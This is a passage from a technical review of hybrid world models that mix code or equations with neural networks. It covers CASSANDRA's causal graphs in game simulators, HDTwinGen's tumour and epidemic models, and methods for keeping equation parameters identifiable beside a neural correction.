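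However, *DMCD* (2026) found no sign of such recall in another system that uses a language model to draft its graphs. The language model could not complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers or identify which paper a dataset came from. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain CASSANDRA's theme park results, because GPT-4.1-mini is older than the game. A business that works in an unusual way would be a harder test, since the prior could rule out a true arrow that seems implausible.

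### Predicting a range of outcomes

A planner needs to know how bad a day could be as well as the average. CASSANDRA therefore trains its networks for continuous variables by quantile regression. The 0.9 quantile of daily customers, for example, is the number that the shop stays below on 90% of days. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe the method as minimising a sum of absolute errors with unequal weights. For an outcome y and a predicted quantile q at level τ, the loss is

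τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.9, each customer above the prediction adds 0.9 to the loss, and each customer below it adds 0.1. Raising the prediction reduces the loss on days with more customers than predicted and increases it on days with fewer. The two effects balance when 10% of days are above the prediction and 90% are below, which makes the prediction the 0.9 quantile.

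A network that has learned many quantiles describes the whole distribution without assuming it is bell-shaped. To simulate a day, the software can choose a level at random and use the matching quantile.

### One day in the coffee shop

In CoffeeShopSimulator, a small game that the researchers use as their first test, the player sets prices and manages stock for 50 days. CASSANDRA's networks predict six variables: money, coffee stock, milk stock, customers, satisfaction and cleanliness. Suppose the manager raises the price of a coffee from $4 to $5. With a graph that follows the game's manual, and with invented numbers, the model would simulate the day like this:

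1. The precondition accepts the new price, and the action function sets it to $5.
2. The satisfaction network takes the new price and yesterday's satisfaction. The software draws a satisfaction of 60 from the predicted range.
3. The customer network takes that 60 and the available stock. The software draws 40 customers.
4. The networks for coffee, milk and cleanliness take the 40 customers, and all three values fall.
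5. The money network takes the 40 customers and the $5 price, and predicts takings of about $200, less the day's costs.

The planner simulates the same day many times with different draws, and continues some of them into the following days.

Suppose a coffee shop's days are equally likely to be busy or quiet. On a busy day it sells 60 coffees for $300 and needs $120 to replace the stock. On a quiet day it sells 20 for $100 and needs $40. The takings always cover the restocking costs. A model that draws the two independently combines quiet takings with busy restocking costs one time in four, and predicts that the shop can't pay. Each variable still has the right average and spread, so its average error is unchanged.

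### Coffee-shop results

The researchers recorded 100 games by a simple rule-based player and used 90 of them for training. They compared four versions of the random part, running each 36 times. In every version, the true simulator supplied the deterministic effects during planning, so this comparison tests the networks and the graph but not the written code.

The "chain" below is what the researchers call a randomly ordered linear graph, in which each variable apparently depends on the one before it. The errors are root mean square errors, averages that give extra weight to large misses.

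| Random part of the model | Final budget | Error in money | Error in customers | Error in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned graph with prior | 9,951 ± 820 | 128.8 | 32.6 | 3.1 |
| Independent variables | 4,853 ± 3,689 | 126.1 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Search from a random graph, no prior | 1,670 ± 1,475 | 127.3 | 31.3 | 2.9 |
| Random chain | 988 ± 698 | 133.2 | 30.3 | 3.0 |

The full system earned twice as much as the version with independent variables and about six times as much as the version without the prior, although its error in predicting money was slightly higher than theirs. The researchers describe the methods' prediction accuracy as statistically the same. That isn't quite right for customers, where the margins of error are 0.5 or less, but the differences there strengthen the main point, because the chain predicted customers best and earned the least.

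In the coffee shop, wrong arrows did more damage than no arrows. The researchers attribute this to brittle correlations. For example, if the rule-based player always bought coffee and milk together, a network could learn to predict milk stock from coffee stock. Its predictions would be right on the recorded games but wrong once the planner bought only coffee. Predictions based on a real cause are more likely to stay accurate when the player's habits change.

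It is less clear how much of the gain came from the prior. The version without the prior also started from a random graph, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the language model's starting graphs.

The researchers also say the search found that satisfaction raises customer numbers on the same day, and that the manual does not state this explicitly. But the manual calls the number of customers "a direct result of their happiness", so the search mainly added the timing.

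### Running a theme park

The second test comes from *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025), also from Skyfall AI. The player manages a park on a 20 by 20 grid and takes one action each morning, such as building a ride or hiring a janitor. Guests then choose what to do at random, with odds that depend partly on their hunger, thirst and other needs. When the researchers replayed identical actions ten times, revenue varied more than cash or the park's value. The relative variation shrank as the number of guests grew.

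Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also showed how much the score depends on the quality of the world model. GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, reached 0.29% of the best human score when it chose actions directly. Looking four steps ahead with a perfect copy of the game raised this to 0.96%. In WALL-E, a language model predicts the next state with the help of learned rules. With these predictions, the score fell to 0.06%, and a game cost $7.22 instead of $0.13.

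The researchers trained CASSANDRA on 84 games played by a planner with access to the true game, then tested it on three new park layouts. They chose six of the many variables in the game's record for the causal graph. The table shows prediction errors for numerical variables, scaled to a common range, and the percentage of parks that avoided bankruptcy. Each survival rate is the midpoint of a 95% confidence interval, so CASSANDRA's rate of 95% is consistent with survival in all 36 runs.

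| World model with tree search | Error, deterministic | Error, random | Survival, 10 days | Survival, 20 days | Survival, 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA | 0.176 | 0.248 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Random chain | 0.197 | 0.249 | 54% | 54% | 47% |
| Independent variables | 0.176 | 0.254 | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| WALL-E | 0.084 | 0.515 | 66% | 52% | 27% |

Assuming independence raised the error on random variables by only 2% but reduced survival from 95% to 29%. The researchers point to the game's tight margins, where hiring janitors at the right time keeps the park clean and protects revenue. Survival was higher with the chain (47%) than with independence (29%), although the intervals overlap. The order was reversed in the coffee shop.

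WALL-E predicted deterministic numbers with less than half of CASSANDRA's error. One cause may be CASSANDRA's repair rule, which accepts rough numerical predictions. Another may be the park's total excitement, which counts duplicate rides for less, using a formula that the manual doesn't give. The WorldCoder version never learned that formula, and its error on deterministic numbers was 0.483. For deterministic categorical variables, CASSANDRA was always right and WALL-E was right 94.4% of the time.

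The survival gap between CASSANDRA and WALL-E is also partly due to speed. WALL-E took about 21 times as long to make predictions, so it was limited to 2 rounds of tree search looking 2 actions ahead, while CASSANDRA ran 90 rounds looking 3 actions ahead. The versions with independent variables and with the chain used the same search settings as CASSANDRA, so they are fairer comparisons.

Survival is also a modest goal. According to the manual, idle rides cost nothing, and the other running costs come from shops, staff and research, so a manager who built nothing and hired no one should stay solvent for all 50 days. The coffee-shop budgets are better evidence that the model helps an agent make money.

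### When accuracy misleads a planner

Researchers had already seen that neural world models with more accurate predictions do not always produce better plans. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem, which arises because training optimizes a model for accurate prediction, while the user wants it to support good decisions.

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) measured prediction error and planning success as they continued to train a neural world model on a block-pushing task. The first pass through the data cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the following passes, the error kept falling but success stayed flat. Across 15 saved versions of the model, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. Their test could not detect changes in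 success smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so it may have missed a small benefit.

On a navigation task, they cut the error by 93%, but planning did not detectably improve. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of the same kind of model on long routes. The least accurate version succeeded 80% of the time, while the two more accurate ones succeeded 14% and 26% of the time. The versions also differed in how much history they used, which could account for the result.

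None of these experiments isolates dependencies between variables. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, who worked with simulated robots and similar bodies. A standard network predicts every part of the next state separately. Their alternative predicts the parts one at a time, and each prediction can use all the earlier ones:

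p(s′ | s, a) = Π_i p(s′_i | s′_1, …, s′_(i−1), s, a)

This is an exact rule of probability, so it requires no independence assumption and no causal graph. The new models gave held-out data a higher likelihood on all nine tasks. They also improved planning and were better at ranking control policies by how well each would perform. For a running humanoid, the rank correlation with the true order rose from 0.35 to 0.90.

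Zhang and colleagues found that models with a high likelihood generally evaluated policies accurately, but among models with a low likelihood, the score predicted accuracy poorly. Likelihood has an advantage over the errors in the tables above because it applies to the whole next state at once. In the invented coffee-shop example, a correct joint model gives each kind of day a probability of 1/2, while the independent model gives it 1/4. Likelihood therefore distinguishes the two models even though they have the same error for each variable.

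Perfect prediction accuracy is a safe guide to how well a model will work for planning. In a small deterministic world, Schwoebel and colleagues scored 7.5 by planning with exact code, the same as with the true environment. Random actions scored 3.8, and planning with a language model's predicted states scored 0.0. That last score is partly due to formatting, because their software treated any reply it couldn't read as no change. Models of random worlds can rarely be this exact, so a model with a good one-step score still needs a check on how its variables move together.

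### Who sorts the variables

CASSANDRA needs someone to decide in advance which variables are deterministic. The researchers call this natural in many realistic domains and leave automating this decision to future work.

A wrong label could do harm. If someone lists the number of daily customers as deterministic, the repair loop will search for a rule behind random variation, as it would with the door that sticks. If someone lists a fixed rule as random, a network will learn to approximate what the code could have computed exactly.

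In a simulator, it's easy to check the labels by replaying the same day and seeing which variables change, much as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did with revenue. That isn't possible in a real coffee shop, where two records that look alike may also differ in something hidden, such as how hungry the guests are. CASSANDRA doesn't estimate hidden variables, so its networks treat any effect that yesterday's visible state doesn't explain as random.

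Some variables follow a fixed rule but depend on a random variable. According to the coffee shop's manual, the number of customers and the price determine revenue, and each cup sold uses up stock. Once the number of customers is known, ordinary arithmetic should give the revenue. But CASSANDRA runs its code before it draws the number of customers, so a network has to learn the multiplication from examples. Adding a third step, in which code runs after the random draws, would keep such rules exact and readable.

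### Reading the arrows

A manager can check the learned graph for mistakes. In the coffee shop, the graph contains a spurious arrow from coffee stock to milk stock. Both fall when customers buy drinks, but neither causes the other to fall, and a manager could easily spot the error. A single large network that predicted all six variables would not show this error.

The arrow from satisfaction to customers means only that the number of customers depends on satisfaction. It doesn't show whether ten more points of satisfaction bring in two customers or twenty, or whether the effect levels off when the shop is full. To find out, a reader would have to vary the satisfaction value and see how the network's output changes, as with any other neural network.

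The same limit applies to editing the model. A manager can change a precondition in one line, but deleting the arrow from coffee to milk removes an input from the milk network, which then needs retraining. If the shop moves to a busier street, the manager would need new data, because the effect of price on demand is not stored in any single number or line of code.

Some alternatives to these networks are easier to read. *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs* (Sick, 2025) makes the same criticism of neural causal models in general, that they don't show the form of each relationship. TRAM-DAGs can model a relationship with anything from a simple regression, whose coefficients a person can read, to a complex network. But the method assumes that the causal graph is known, and CASSANDRA has to learn its graph.

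## Equations with a neural correction added: HDTwinGen

HDTwinGen predicts a variable by adding the outputs of an equation and a network, whereas CASSANDRA uses code for some variables and networks for others. It is meant for quantities that change continuously, such as the size of a tumour or the spread of an infection, where scientists often have an equation that is roughly right. The network supplies the residual, the part of the change that the equation misses.

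Holt, Liu and van der Schaar (2024), in *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems*, call such a model a hybrid digital twin. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that people use to try out actions, such as a course of treatment. For a state x and an action u, the model gives a rate of change:

dx/dt = f_mech(x, u) + f_neural(x, u)

The first part of an HDTwinGen model is a mechanistic equation and the second is a neural network. Holt and colleagues describe HDTwinGen as the first system to automate the design of such hybrids. A few months earlier, Li, Fox and Goodman also had a language model revise equations that contained a network (*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, 2024), but the researchers supplied the initial hybrid. HDTwinGen starts from a description of the variables and a log of their values.

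### How the search works

A person writes the description, including units and ranges, and an outline of the program. GPT-4 fills in the outline with one component for each state variable. Gradient descent then fits the equation's coefficients and the network's weights together by minimising the squared error on the training data. The software measures the error on separate validation data, overall and for each variable. A second agent, also GPT-4, reads the best programs with their errors and fitted coefficients, and writes advice for the next draft. After 20 drafts, HDTwinGen selects the program with the lowest validation error.

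The software keeps the best 16 programs as examples for later drafts. With only 20 drafts, it discards at most four, so the search probably depends more on the advice than on this selection.

The advice can be specific. In a run on a plankton dataset, the fitted growth rate of the algae was negative. The second agent pointed out that the algae would then decline even with no predators, and recommended forcing the rate to stay positive. It could not have spotted this problem from the weights of a plain neural network, because they have no biological meaning.

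HDTwinGen prompts GPT-4 to start with plain equations and add a network only once the equations stop improving. In the tumour run that the paper prints, the first three drafts used only equations and had errors of 4.41, 4.23 and 2.90. GPT-4 added a network in the fourth draft, although the equations were still improving and the error had just fallen by almost a third. The error fell to 1.25 in that draft, 0.18 in the fifth and 0.07 in the twelfth. The fourth draft also changed the equations for both treatments, so the improvement may not be due to the network alone.

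HDTwinGen depends heavily on what the language model already knows. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 raised the error on tumours treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy from 0.13 to 46. Keeping GPT-4 but removing the description and making the variable names meaningless raised the error to 1.5.

### The tumour model

The final program for tumours treated with both therapies looks roughly like this, where V is the tumour's volume and C is the concentration of the drug:

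```python
def rates(V, C, chemo, radio):
    # equations
    dV = (alpha * V * (1 - V / kappa)             # growth
          - beta * C * V / (theta + C)            # drug
          - gamma * radio * V / (1 + exp(-rho * (radio - 1)))
          - eta * C * radio * V / (1 + zeta * V)) # both together
    dC = chemo - delta * C**1.5                   # dose and decay

    # neural correction
    fix = network(V, C, chemo, radio)
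    return dV + fix[0], dC + fix[1]
```

In the full program, `kappa` also depends on the doses and `delta` on the tumour's volume. The equations have 11 named parameters, and the network has 234 unnamed ones. A single network corrects both variables, so the components are less separate than the description of the method suggests.

The data came from a simulator, so the true equations are known:

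dV/dt = (ρ log(K/V) − β_c C − α_r d − β_r d²) × V

dC/dt = −0.5 C, plus any new dose

Here d is the radiation dose. The generated program has the right causes, since the tumour grows by itself and both treatments shrink it, but most of its formulas differ from the simulator's. In the simulator, the drug's effect is proportional to its concentration, the two treatments don't interact, and the drug decays at a constant rate that doesn't depend on the tumour. A doctor who read the generated program as a discovery about cancer would learn several false things, even though its predictions are accurate.

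### Errors on six datasets

The table gives mean squared errors on test data, averaged over ten runs. Errors are not comparable across rows. The "expert equations" are standard textbook models with fitted parameters, and the transformer is a neural network that predicts the next state directly.

| Dataset | Transformer | Expert equations | HDTwinGen, equations only | HDTwinGen, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
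| Tumour, untreated | 7.48 | 904 | 59.4 | 4.41 |
| Tumour, chemotherapy | 0.348 | 200 | 4.8 | 0.089 |
| Tumour, both treatments | 0.216 | 6.39 | 2.42 | 0.131 |
| Hares and lynxes | 716 | 346 | 337 | 291 |
| Plankton | 0.000037 | 0.0127 | 0.00011 | 0.0000025 |
| COVID-19 | 0.309 | 7.88 | 5.92 | 1.72 |

HDTwinGen had the lowest error on five of the six. The transformer did better on COVID-19, with an error of 0.31 against HDTwinGen's 1.72, although the paper's text says HDTwinGen had the lowest error on all six. Results varied a lot between runs, and the 95% interval for HDTwinGen on COVID-19 is ±2.28. The paper also lists COVID-19 errors of about 0.045 at two other settings for the randomness of GPT-4's output, which would beat the transformer. But their intervals, ±2.37 and ±3.95, are impossibly wide, because ten non-negative errors with such a small average can't vary that much.

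The network helped least on the hare and lynx data, the only dataset that comes from historical records of the fur trade. It cut the error by 14% there, and by a factor of at least 13 on the tumour and plankton data. One series of 63 yearly training values may be too short for a network to learn much from.

These experiments also test only prediction. The paper's error formula compares each prediction with the state one step later, and no experiment uses a model to choose a treatment.

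HDTwinGen does not address randomness or hidden state either. Its programs return one rate of change, and fitting them by squared error makes them predict an average. In the COVID-19 simulator, individual people infect each other by chance, but a fitted program cannot estimate the probability of an epidemic much worse than the average.

A neural correction can make up for a wrong formula, but it can't respond to a variable it never receives. In a further experiment, Holt and colleagues altered the tumour simulator in five ways to produce equations that GPT-4 could not have seen before. When they made the two treatments interact, HDTwinGen's error was only 0.07. When they added an effect that rises and falls with time, the error was 54, hardly better than the 56 of a single draft with fitted parameters. The printed program outline for this task does not include time among the inputs, so neither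 the equations nor the network could account for where in the cycle the tumour was.

### Tumours larger than any in the training data

To test how well the models extrapolate, Holt and colleagues trained them on tumours with starting volumes of up to 574 cm³ and tested them on tumours that started at 804 to 1,149 cm³. They shortened the time step from a day to an hour so that tumour volumes in the two sets never overlapped.

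| Model | Error, familiar sizes | Error, larger tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.026 | 11,900 |
| Neural rate model (DyNODE) | 0.012 | 1.75 |
| Fitted equations (SINDy) | 0.30 | 5.9 |
| HDTwinGen's first draft, fitted | 3.49 | 4.84 |
| HDTwinGen | 0.009 | 0.085 |

HDTwinGen's error grew about tenfold, and the transformer's grew by a factor of roughly 450,000. This comparison overstates HDTwinGen's advantage. The transformer outputs the next volume, so it would have to produce numbers far larger than any in its training data. HDTwinGen outputs a rate of change, which the software adds to the current volume. The volume barely changes over an hour, so even a poor rate gives a fairly good prediction.

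DyNODE is a fairer comparison because it is also a neural network that predicts a rate. Its error on larger tumours was about 20 times HDTwinGen's, which is still good evidence that equations help. For instance, an equation can represent a treatment's effect as proportional to the tumour's volume at any size. The test did not include the final program without its network, so it does not show how much of the result came from the equations.

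### Simulating a lockdown

The paper's most direct evidence about readability is a test of editing. For COVID-19, HDTwinGen had produced an SEIR model with neural corrections. An SEIR model divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people, and new infections occur at the rate

β × S × I / N

where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, N is the population, and β measures how readily the disease spreads.

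Holt and colleagues trained the model only on data from before day 19 of the simulated epidemic, when a lockdown began. They then described the lockdown to the language model in words and asked it to adapt the program. The language model reduced the transmission rate, β, by about 70%. The researchers estimate that the simulator's lockdown was equivalent to a reduction of about 75%, so transmission in the edited program was about a fifth too high (30% of its original level instead of 25%).

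This is an advantage of having a named parameter, because a plain neural network would need data from a lockdown to make the same change. Holt and colleagues call HDTwinGen the only method that can make this change by adjusting one parameter, but the ordinary SEIR model among their expert equations also has a β.

A language model made the edit, so the test does not show that a person could find the right parameter and predict the effect of changing it. The size of the cut came from the language model's general knowledge, not from the program. The paper covers only this one edit and compares the forecast with the true epidemic only in a graph.

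It also leaves out the network, which learned its correction from an epidemic without a lockdown. Suppose the equation accounts for 80 of every 100 new infections and the network adds the other 20. Cutting β by 70% reduces the equation's share to 24. If the network still adds 20, the total is 44, so infections fall by only 56%. In practice the network's output would change as the epidemic did, but nothing makes it change in proportion to β.

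### How much of a prediction comes from the network

Holt and colleagues chose to add the network's output to that of the equations because a sum makes the two contributions easy to separate, but they do not report the contributions. Their table of errors compares HDTwinGen with and without networks, which shows how much accuracy the networks add, but the two versions came from separate searches and may have different equations. The difference in error also doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from the network, since a network could supply half of a prediction without changing the error much.

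*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026), which models how patients' weight responds to treatment, does measure the correction, and reports all its results according to the size of the residual in the fitted model.

For the tumour model, the printed log is detailed enough to work out one case. The fifth draft has the same equations as the final program, and the log gives its fitted values. Its rate of drug decay is

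delta = −0.0288 + 0.00033 × V

The first number, labelled the base decay rate in the code, is negative. `delta` is also negative for any tumour smaller than 87 cm³, so the equation predicts that the drug will build up in the body without a new dose. For a tumour of 50 cm³ and a drug concentration of 5 mg/m³, the equation predicts a rise of 0.14 over the next day, while the true change is a fall of 2.5. The network has to contribute −2.64 to correct this, which is larger in size than the true change.

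The line labelled as decay gets even the direction of change wrong on its own. The draft's predictions of the drug were still accurate on average, so the network must have been compensating for much of this error. The final program resets the base rate to a positive starting value, but the code does not keep it positive during fitting, and the paper does not report the final fitted values.

HDTwinGen fits the equation and the network together and does not penalise large corrections, so the fitting does not favour the equation when the network could fit the same data. A more cautious procedure is to fit the equation first, as Li and colleagues did for their hybrid predator-prey models. They then froze the equation's parameters while they trained the network. *Integrating Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models for Neurological Disorders through Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes a similar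 design that trains only the network, using the equation's errors as the target.

### Later systems

Most systems from 2025 and 2026 do not add a neural correction. Two of them, both from 2025, came from van der Schaar's group at Cambridge, which had built HDTwinGen.

Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, had a language model design a simulator out of separate modules, such as patient arrivals and bed allocation in a hospital. The simulator has no neural correction. HDTwinGen needs gradients to fit its parameters, which rules out many programs with random draws or sudden events. G-Sim instead runs the simulator with different parameter values and compares the output with the data. It uses either an evolutionary search, which finds a single best set of values, or a neural network trained to estimate a probability distribution over the values. That network plays no part in the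 simulation itself. A G-Sim program can therefore produce a range of outcomes, and a reader can trace each one to code. The estimated uncertainty covers only the parameters, not whether the language model chose the right modules.

Amad, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models*, replaced the equations with a language model. They argue that a hybrid needs a new design and more training whenever someone adds a variable, such as a newly approved drug. In their system, CALM-DT, the language model predicts each next state from a description of the patient and records of similar patients, so a drug can be added by adding text to the prompt. But the model is no longer a readable program, so a person can't trace a prediction to a formula or change a parameter such as β.

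The most direct successor keeps both the equation and the network but connects them differently. Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?*, have the network predict the equation's parameters instead of correcting its output:

prediction = f_mech(θ), where θ = f_neural(data)

In an epidemic model, for example, the network takes case counts and search trends as input and outputs a value of β for each day and place, which the equation then uses to compute infections. Guan and colleagues also made the task more realistic by hiding part of the state, so the models receive reported infections but not the numbers of susceptible or exposed people.

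The NIMMGen paper compares its own system, NIMMGen, with HDTwinGen on nine datasets of this kind. HDTwinGen rewrites the whole program in each draft, while NIMMGen makes one small change at a time and explores several branches, so a bad draft does less damage. The table shows root-mean-square errors on five of the datasets when the language model had to write both the equation and the network. The LSTM is an ordinary neural network with memory.

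| Dataset | LSTM | HDTwinGen | NIMMGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Bogotá | 634 | 765 | 399 |
| COVID-19, Medellín | 587 | 676 | 530 |
| Influenza, United States | 87 | 164 | 8 |
| MRSA infections, Virginia | 167 | 133 | 39 |
| Tumour, both treatments | 0.93 | 1.47 | 0.23 |

HDTwinGen did worse than the LSTM on five of the nine datasets, and on average 27% of its programs failed to run. Writing the network seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers supplied a network for influenza and HDTwinGen had to write only the equation, its error fell from 164 to 9. The comparison is somewhat unfair because HDTwinGen was designed for fully visible systems and for corrections that add to an equation. Each figure is also an average of only three runs. Still, the results suggest that HDTwinGen's 2024 lead over neural networks depended on tasks that suited it.

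Having the network set the parameters also makes some edits more reliable. Guan and colleagues simulated social distancing in Bogotá by reducing the transmission rate from day 270 onwards. Every predicted infection depends on that rate, so the reduction applies to all of them, with no separate correction left unchanged. In the example with 100 infections, a 70% cut would at first remove 70 of them instead of 56. As expected, stronger distancing produced lower peaks and fewer total cases. Nobody knows what effect distancing would have had in that period, so this shows only that the model responds in the right direction.

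A reader can look up the value of β for any day but can't see why the network produced it, so they have to take it on trust. Guan and colleagues say that future work still needs to check whether each part of a generated model corresponds to something real.

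## Whether the equations keep their meaning beside a neural correction

One draft of HDTwinGen's tumour model had a drug-decay coefficient with the wrong sign, but it still predicted well because the network compensated for the error. The same can happen in any model that adds a flexible network to an equation. The data determine the sum of the two parts but not how to divide it, so the equation's parameters can take almost any value without changing the predictions. The parameters are therefore unidentifiable and unsafe to interpret.

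### One system with many perfect fits

Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate

dx/dt = −2x + 0.3x³

A modeller knows only that x tends to return to zero, so the readable part of the model is −kx, and a network g(x) supplies the rest. The model matches the true rate exactly whenever

g(x) = (k − 2)x + 0.3x³

A flexible network can learn this function for any k. The table shows five values of k, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and sizes measured as root mean squares.

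| k | What the network has to learn | Size of the correction | Relative to −kx |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3x + 0.3x³ | 1.63 | 282% |
| 1 | −x + 0.3x³ | 0.48 | 82% |
| 1.82 | −0.18x + 0.3x³ | 0.05 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.3x³ | 0.11 | 10% |
| 3 | x + 0.3x³ | 0.68 | 39% |

All five models predict perfectly, including the one with k = −1, whose equation pushes x away from zero. Even unlimited, noise-free data would not help choose between them.

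Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, states the problem in general terms. Let L(θ, φ) be the prediction error with equation parameters θ and network weights φ. The profile loss is the lowest error that any network can reach for a given θ:

J(θ) = min_φ L(θ, φ)

If J is equally low for every θ, minimising the error gives no information about the equation.

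The problem also occurs in real machines. In *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*, Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023) modelled the motor voltage needed to turn one axis of a hospital X-ray machine. Their equation covered inertia, gravity and simple friction, and a network covered the pull of a cable and irregular friction. They trained the model once to minimise error alone, and once with a penalty on any network output that the equation could have produced itself. The typical errors were similar, at 0.046 and 0.038 volts, but the network contributed 1.410 volts in the first model and 0.325 volts in the second. The equation alone had an error of 0.321 volts, so the second network contributed about as much as the equation lacked, and the first contributed over four times as much.

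### Choosing the smallest correction

One way to choose between perfect fits is to take the one with the smallest correction. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called APHYNITY, which minimises the size of the network's output while requiring the equation and network together to reproduce the data.

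In the example, the mean square of the correction is

(k − 2)²/3 + 0.12(k − 2) + 0.09/7

This is smallest when 2(k − 2)/3 + 0.12 = 0, which gives k = 1.82. So the method gives a single answer, but not the 2 in the true equation. Between −1 and 1, the curve 0.3x³ partly resembles the straight line 0.18x, and the readable part absorbs that line because that leaves less for the network to fit.

The value 1.82 is correct if k is meant to be the slope of the straight line that best fits the true rates over this range, and fitting −kx without a network would give the same value. But if k is meant to be a physical constant, such as the strength of the pull back to zero when x is small, 1.82 is 9% too low.

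Yin and colleagues prove conditions under which a smallest correction exists and is unique. They treat each allowed equation as a point in a space of functions, and the true dynamics as another point. A smallest correction always exists if the set of allowed equations is *proximinal*, meaning that every point in the space has at least one nearest member of the set. It is unique if the set is *Chebyshev*, meaning that every point has exactly one nearest member.

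Either condition can fail in the example. If k must be greater than 2, no smallest correction exists, because moving k closer to 2 always shrinks the correction and 2 itself is not allowed. If k can only be 1 or 2.64, the smallest correction is not unique, because both values are equally far from 1.82. Yin and colleagues write that their conditions guarantee "recovering the proper physical parameters", but when k can be any real number, the example meets both conditions and still gives 1.82. The conditions guarantee only a unique nearest equation in the allowed set, and its parameters may differ from those of the true equation.

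The smallest correction gives the true parameter when the missing part is uncorrelated with the readable part. If the missing term were 0.3x² instead of 0.3x³, the fitted parameter would be exactly 2, because x and x² are uncorrelated over a range centred on zero. One of APHYNITY's tests, a simulated pendulum whose equation lacks friction, nearly meets this condition. Friction depends on the pendulum's velocity and gravity's pull depends on its angle, and the two are nearly uncorrelated over many swings.

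APHYNITY minimises the size of the correction plus a weight λ times the error over whole simulated trajectories. After each round of training, it raises λ in proportion to the remaining error, so error counts for more until the model fits. Yin and colleagues report that this recovers parameters better than fitting the incomplete equation alone. The two methods agree in the example because the example fits rates directly. Over a whole trajectory, an equation without friction drifts away from the damped pendulum, and the fitting can distort the frequency to compensate.

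### Preferring a simple correction to a small one

Takeishi instead assumes that good equation parameters leave the network a simple task. A network compensating for a wrong equation may need very precisely tuned weights, so the method looks for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely increase the error.

The training procedure is called sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it finds a small change to the network's weights that increases the error as much as possible, works out how to reduce the error from there, and applies that update to the original weights. Takeishi perturbs the network but not the equation, because the method should avoid producing a parameter that can change without affecting the error. On a pendulum task, perturbing both made the error in the estimated frequency ten times larger.

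The next table gives the average error in the estimated parameter over five runs. "Small weights" is an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights. In the first two tasks, "Small correction" is APHYNITY's penalty. In the other two, the network transforms the equation's output instead of adding to it, so "Small correction" penalizes the difference between the full model and a version that relies on the equation alone.

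| Parameter | Reference value | Small weights | Small correction | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum frequency | 0.667 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Duffing oscillator, linear term | 1 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum frequency, from images | 0.667 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel, airflow ratio | 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

The Duffing oscillator is very similar to the worked example. Its true equation has a linear and a cubic term, and the readable part has only the linear term. The estimate was off by 19% with a penalty on the size of the correction, and by 1.3% with sharpness-aware training. A plausible reason is that the smallest correction is not the simplest. In the worked example, the smallest correction, −0.18x + 0.3x³, crosses zero three times between −1 and 1, whereas 0.3x³ crosses it once.

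The wind-tunnel data come from a real device. The airflow ratio must lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.695 means the estimate fell to almost zero. The network still predicted the pressure about as well as before.

The table shows each method's best result, not what a user should expect. For every method, Takeishi reported the model with the lowest parameter error, which can only be identified by knowing the true parameters. Prediction error would not have reliably identified it. On the first pendulum task, the model with the most accurate frequency had about five times the prediction error of the others.

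Flatness is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, because rescaling a network's weights can change how flat the minimum is without changing any prediction. Takeishi acknowledges that the method does not guarantee the correct value, and argues that an incomplete equation often has no single correct value.

### When the form of the equation is also unknown

These methods assume that someone has already chosen the equation's terms. A common way to find them is to start with a library of candidates, such as x, x² and sin x, and fit a coefficient for each. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values pushes most of them to zero. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) shows that this penalty breaks APHYNITY's separation between equation and network, because it also shrinks the coefficients of terms that belong in the equation.

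In their counterexample, the true dynamics are the sum of two uncorrelated library terms, so the network isn't needed. With penalty weights of 0.2 on the coefficients and 1 on the correction, the best fit gives each term a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 1, and the network supplies another 0.1 of each term. The network relearns part of the equation because this adds less to the total penalty than larger coefficients would.

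OrthoReg replaces the penalty on the correction's size with a penalty on its overlap with the library:

λ × Σ_j (average of g(x) × φ_j(x) over the data)²

Here φ_j is the j-th library term and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the network's output is uncorrelated with, or orthogonal to, every term. Richter and Kilbertus prove that the overlap at the best fit is at most 1/λ times the training score of the best model without a network, so the overlap approaches zero as λ grows.

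In the counterexample, a very strong overlap penalty raises the coefficients to 0.9 and reduces the network's output to zero. The missing 0.1 of each term then shows up as a prediction error, which a person can notice.

OrthoReg does not recover the true k in the worked example either. If the library contains only x, the correction must be uncorrelated with x, which forces k = 1.82. Adding x³ to the library would let the fit recover the coefficients 2 and 0.3, apart from some shrinkage. The fix is therefore to add the missing term, which no penalty on the network can replace.

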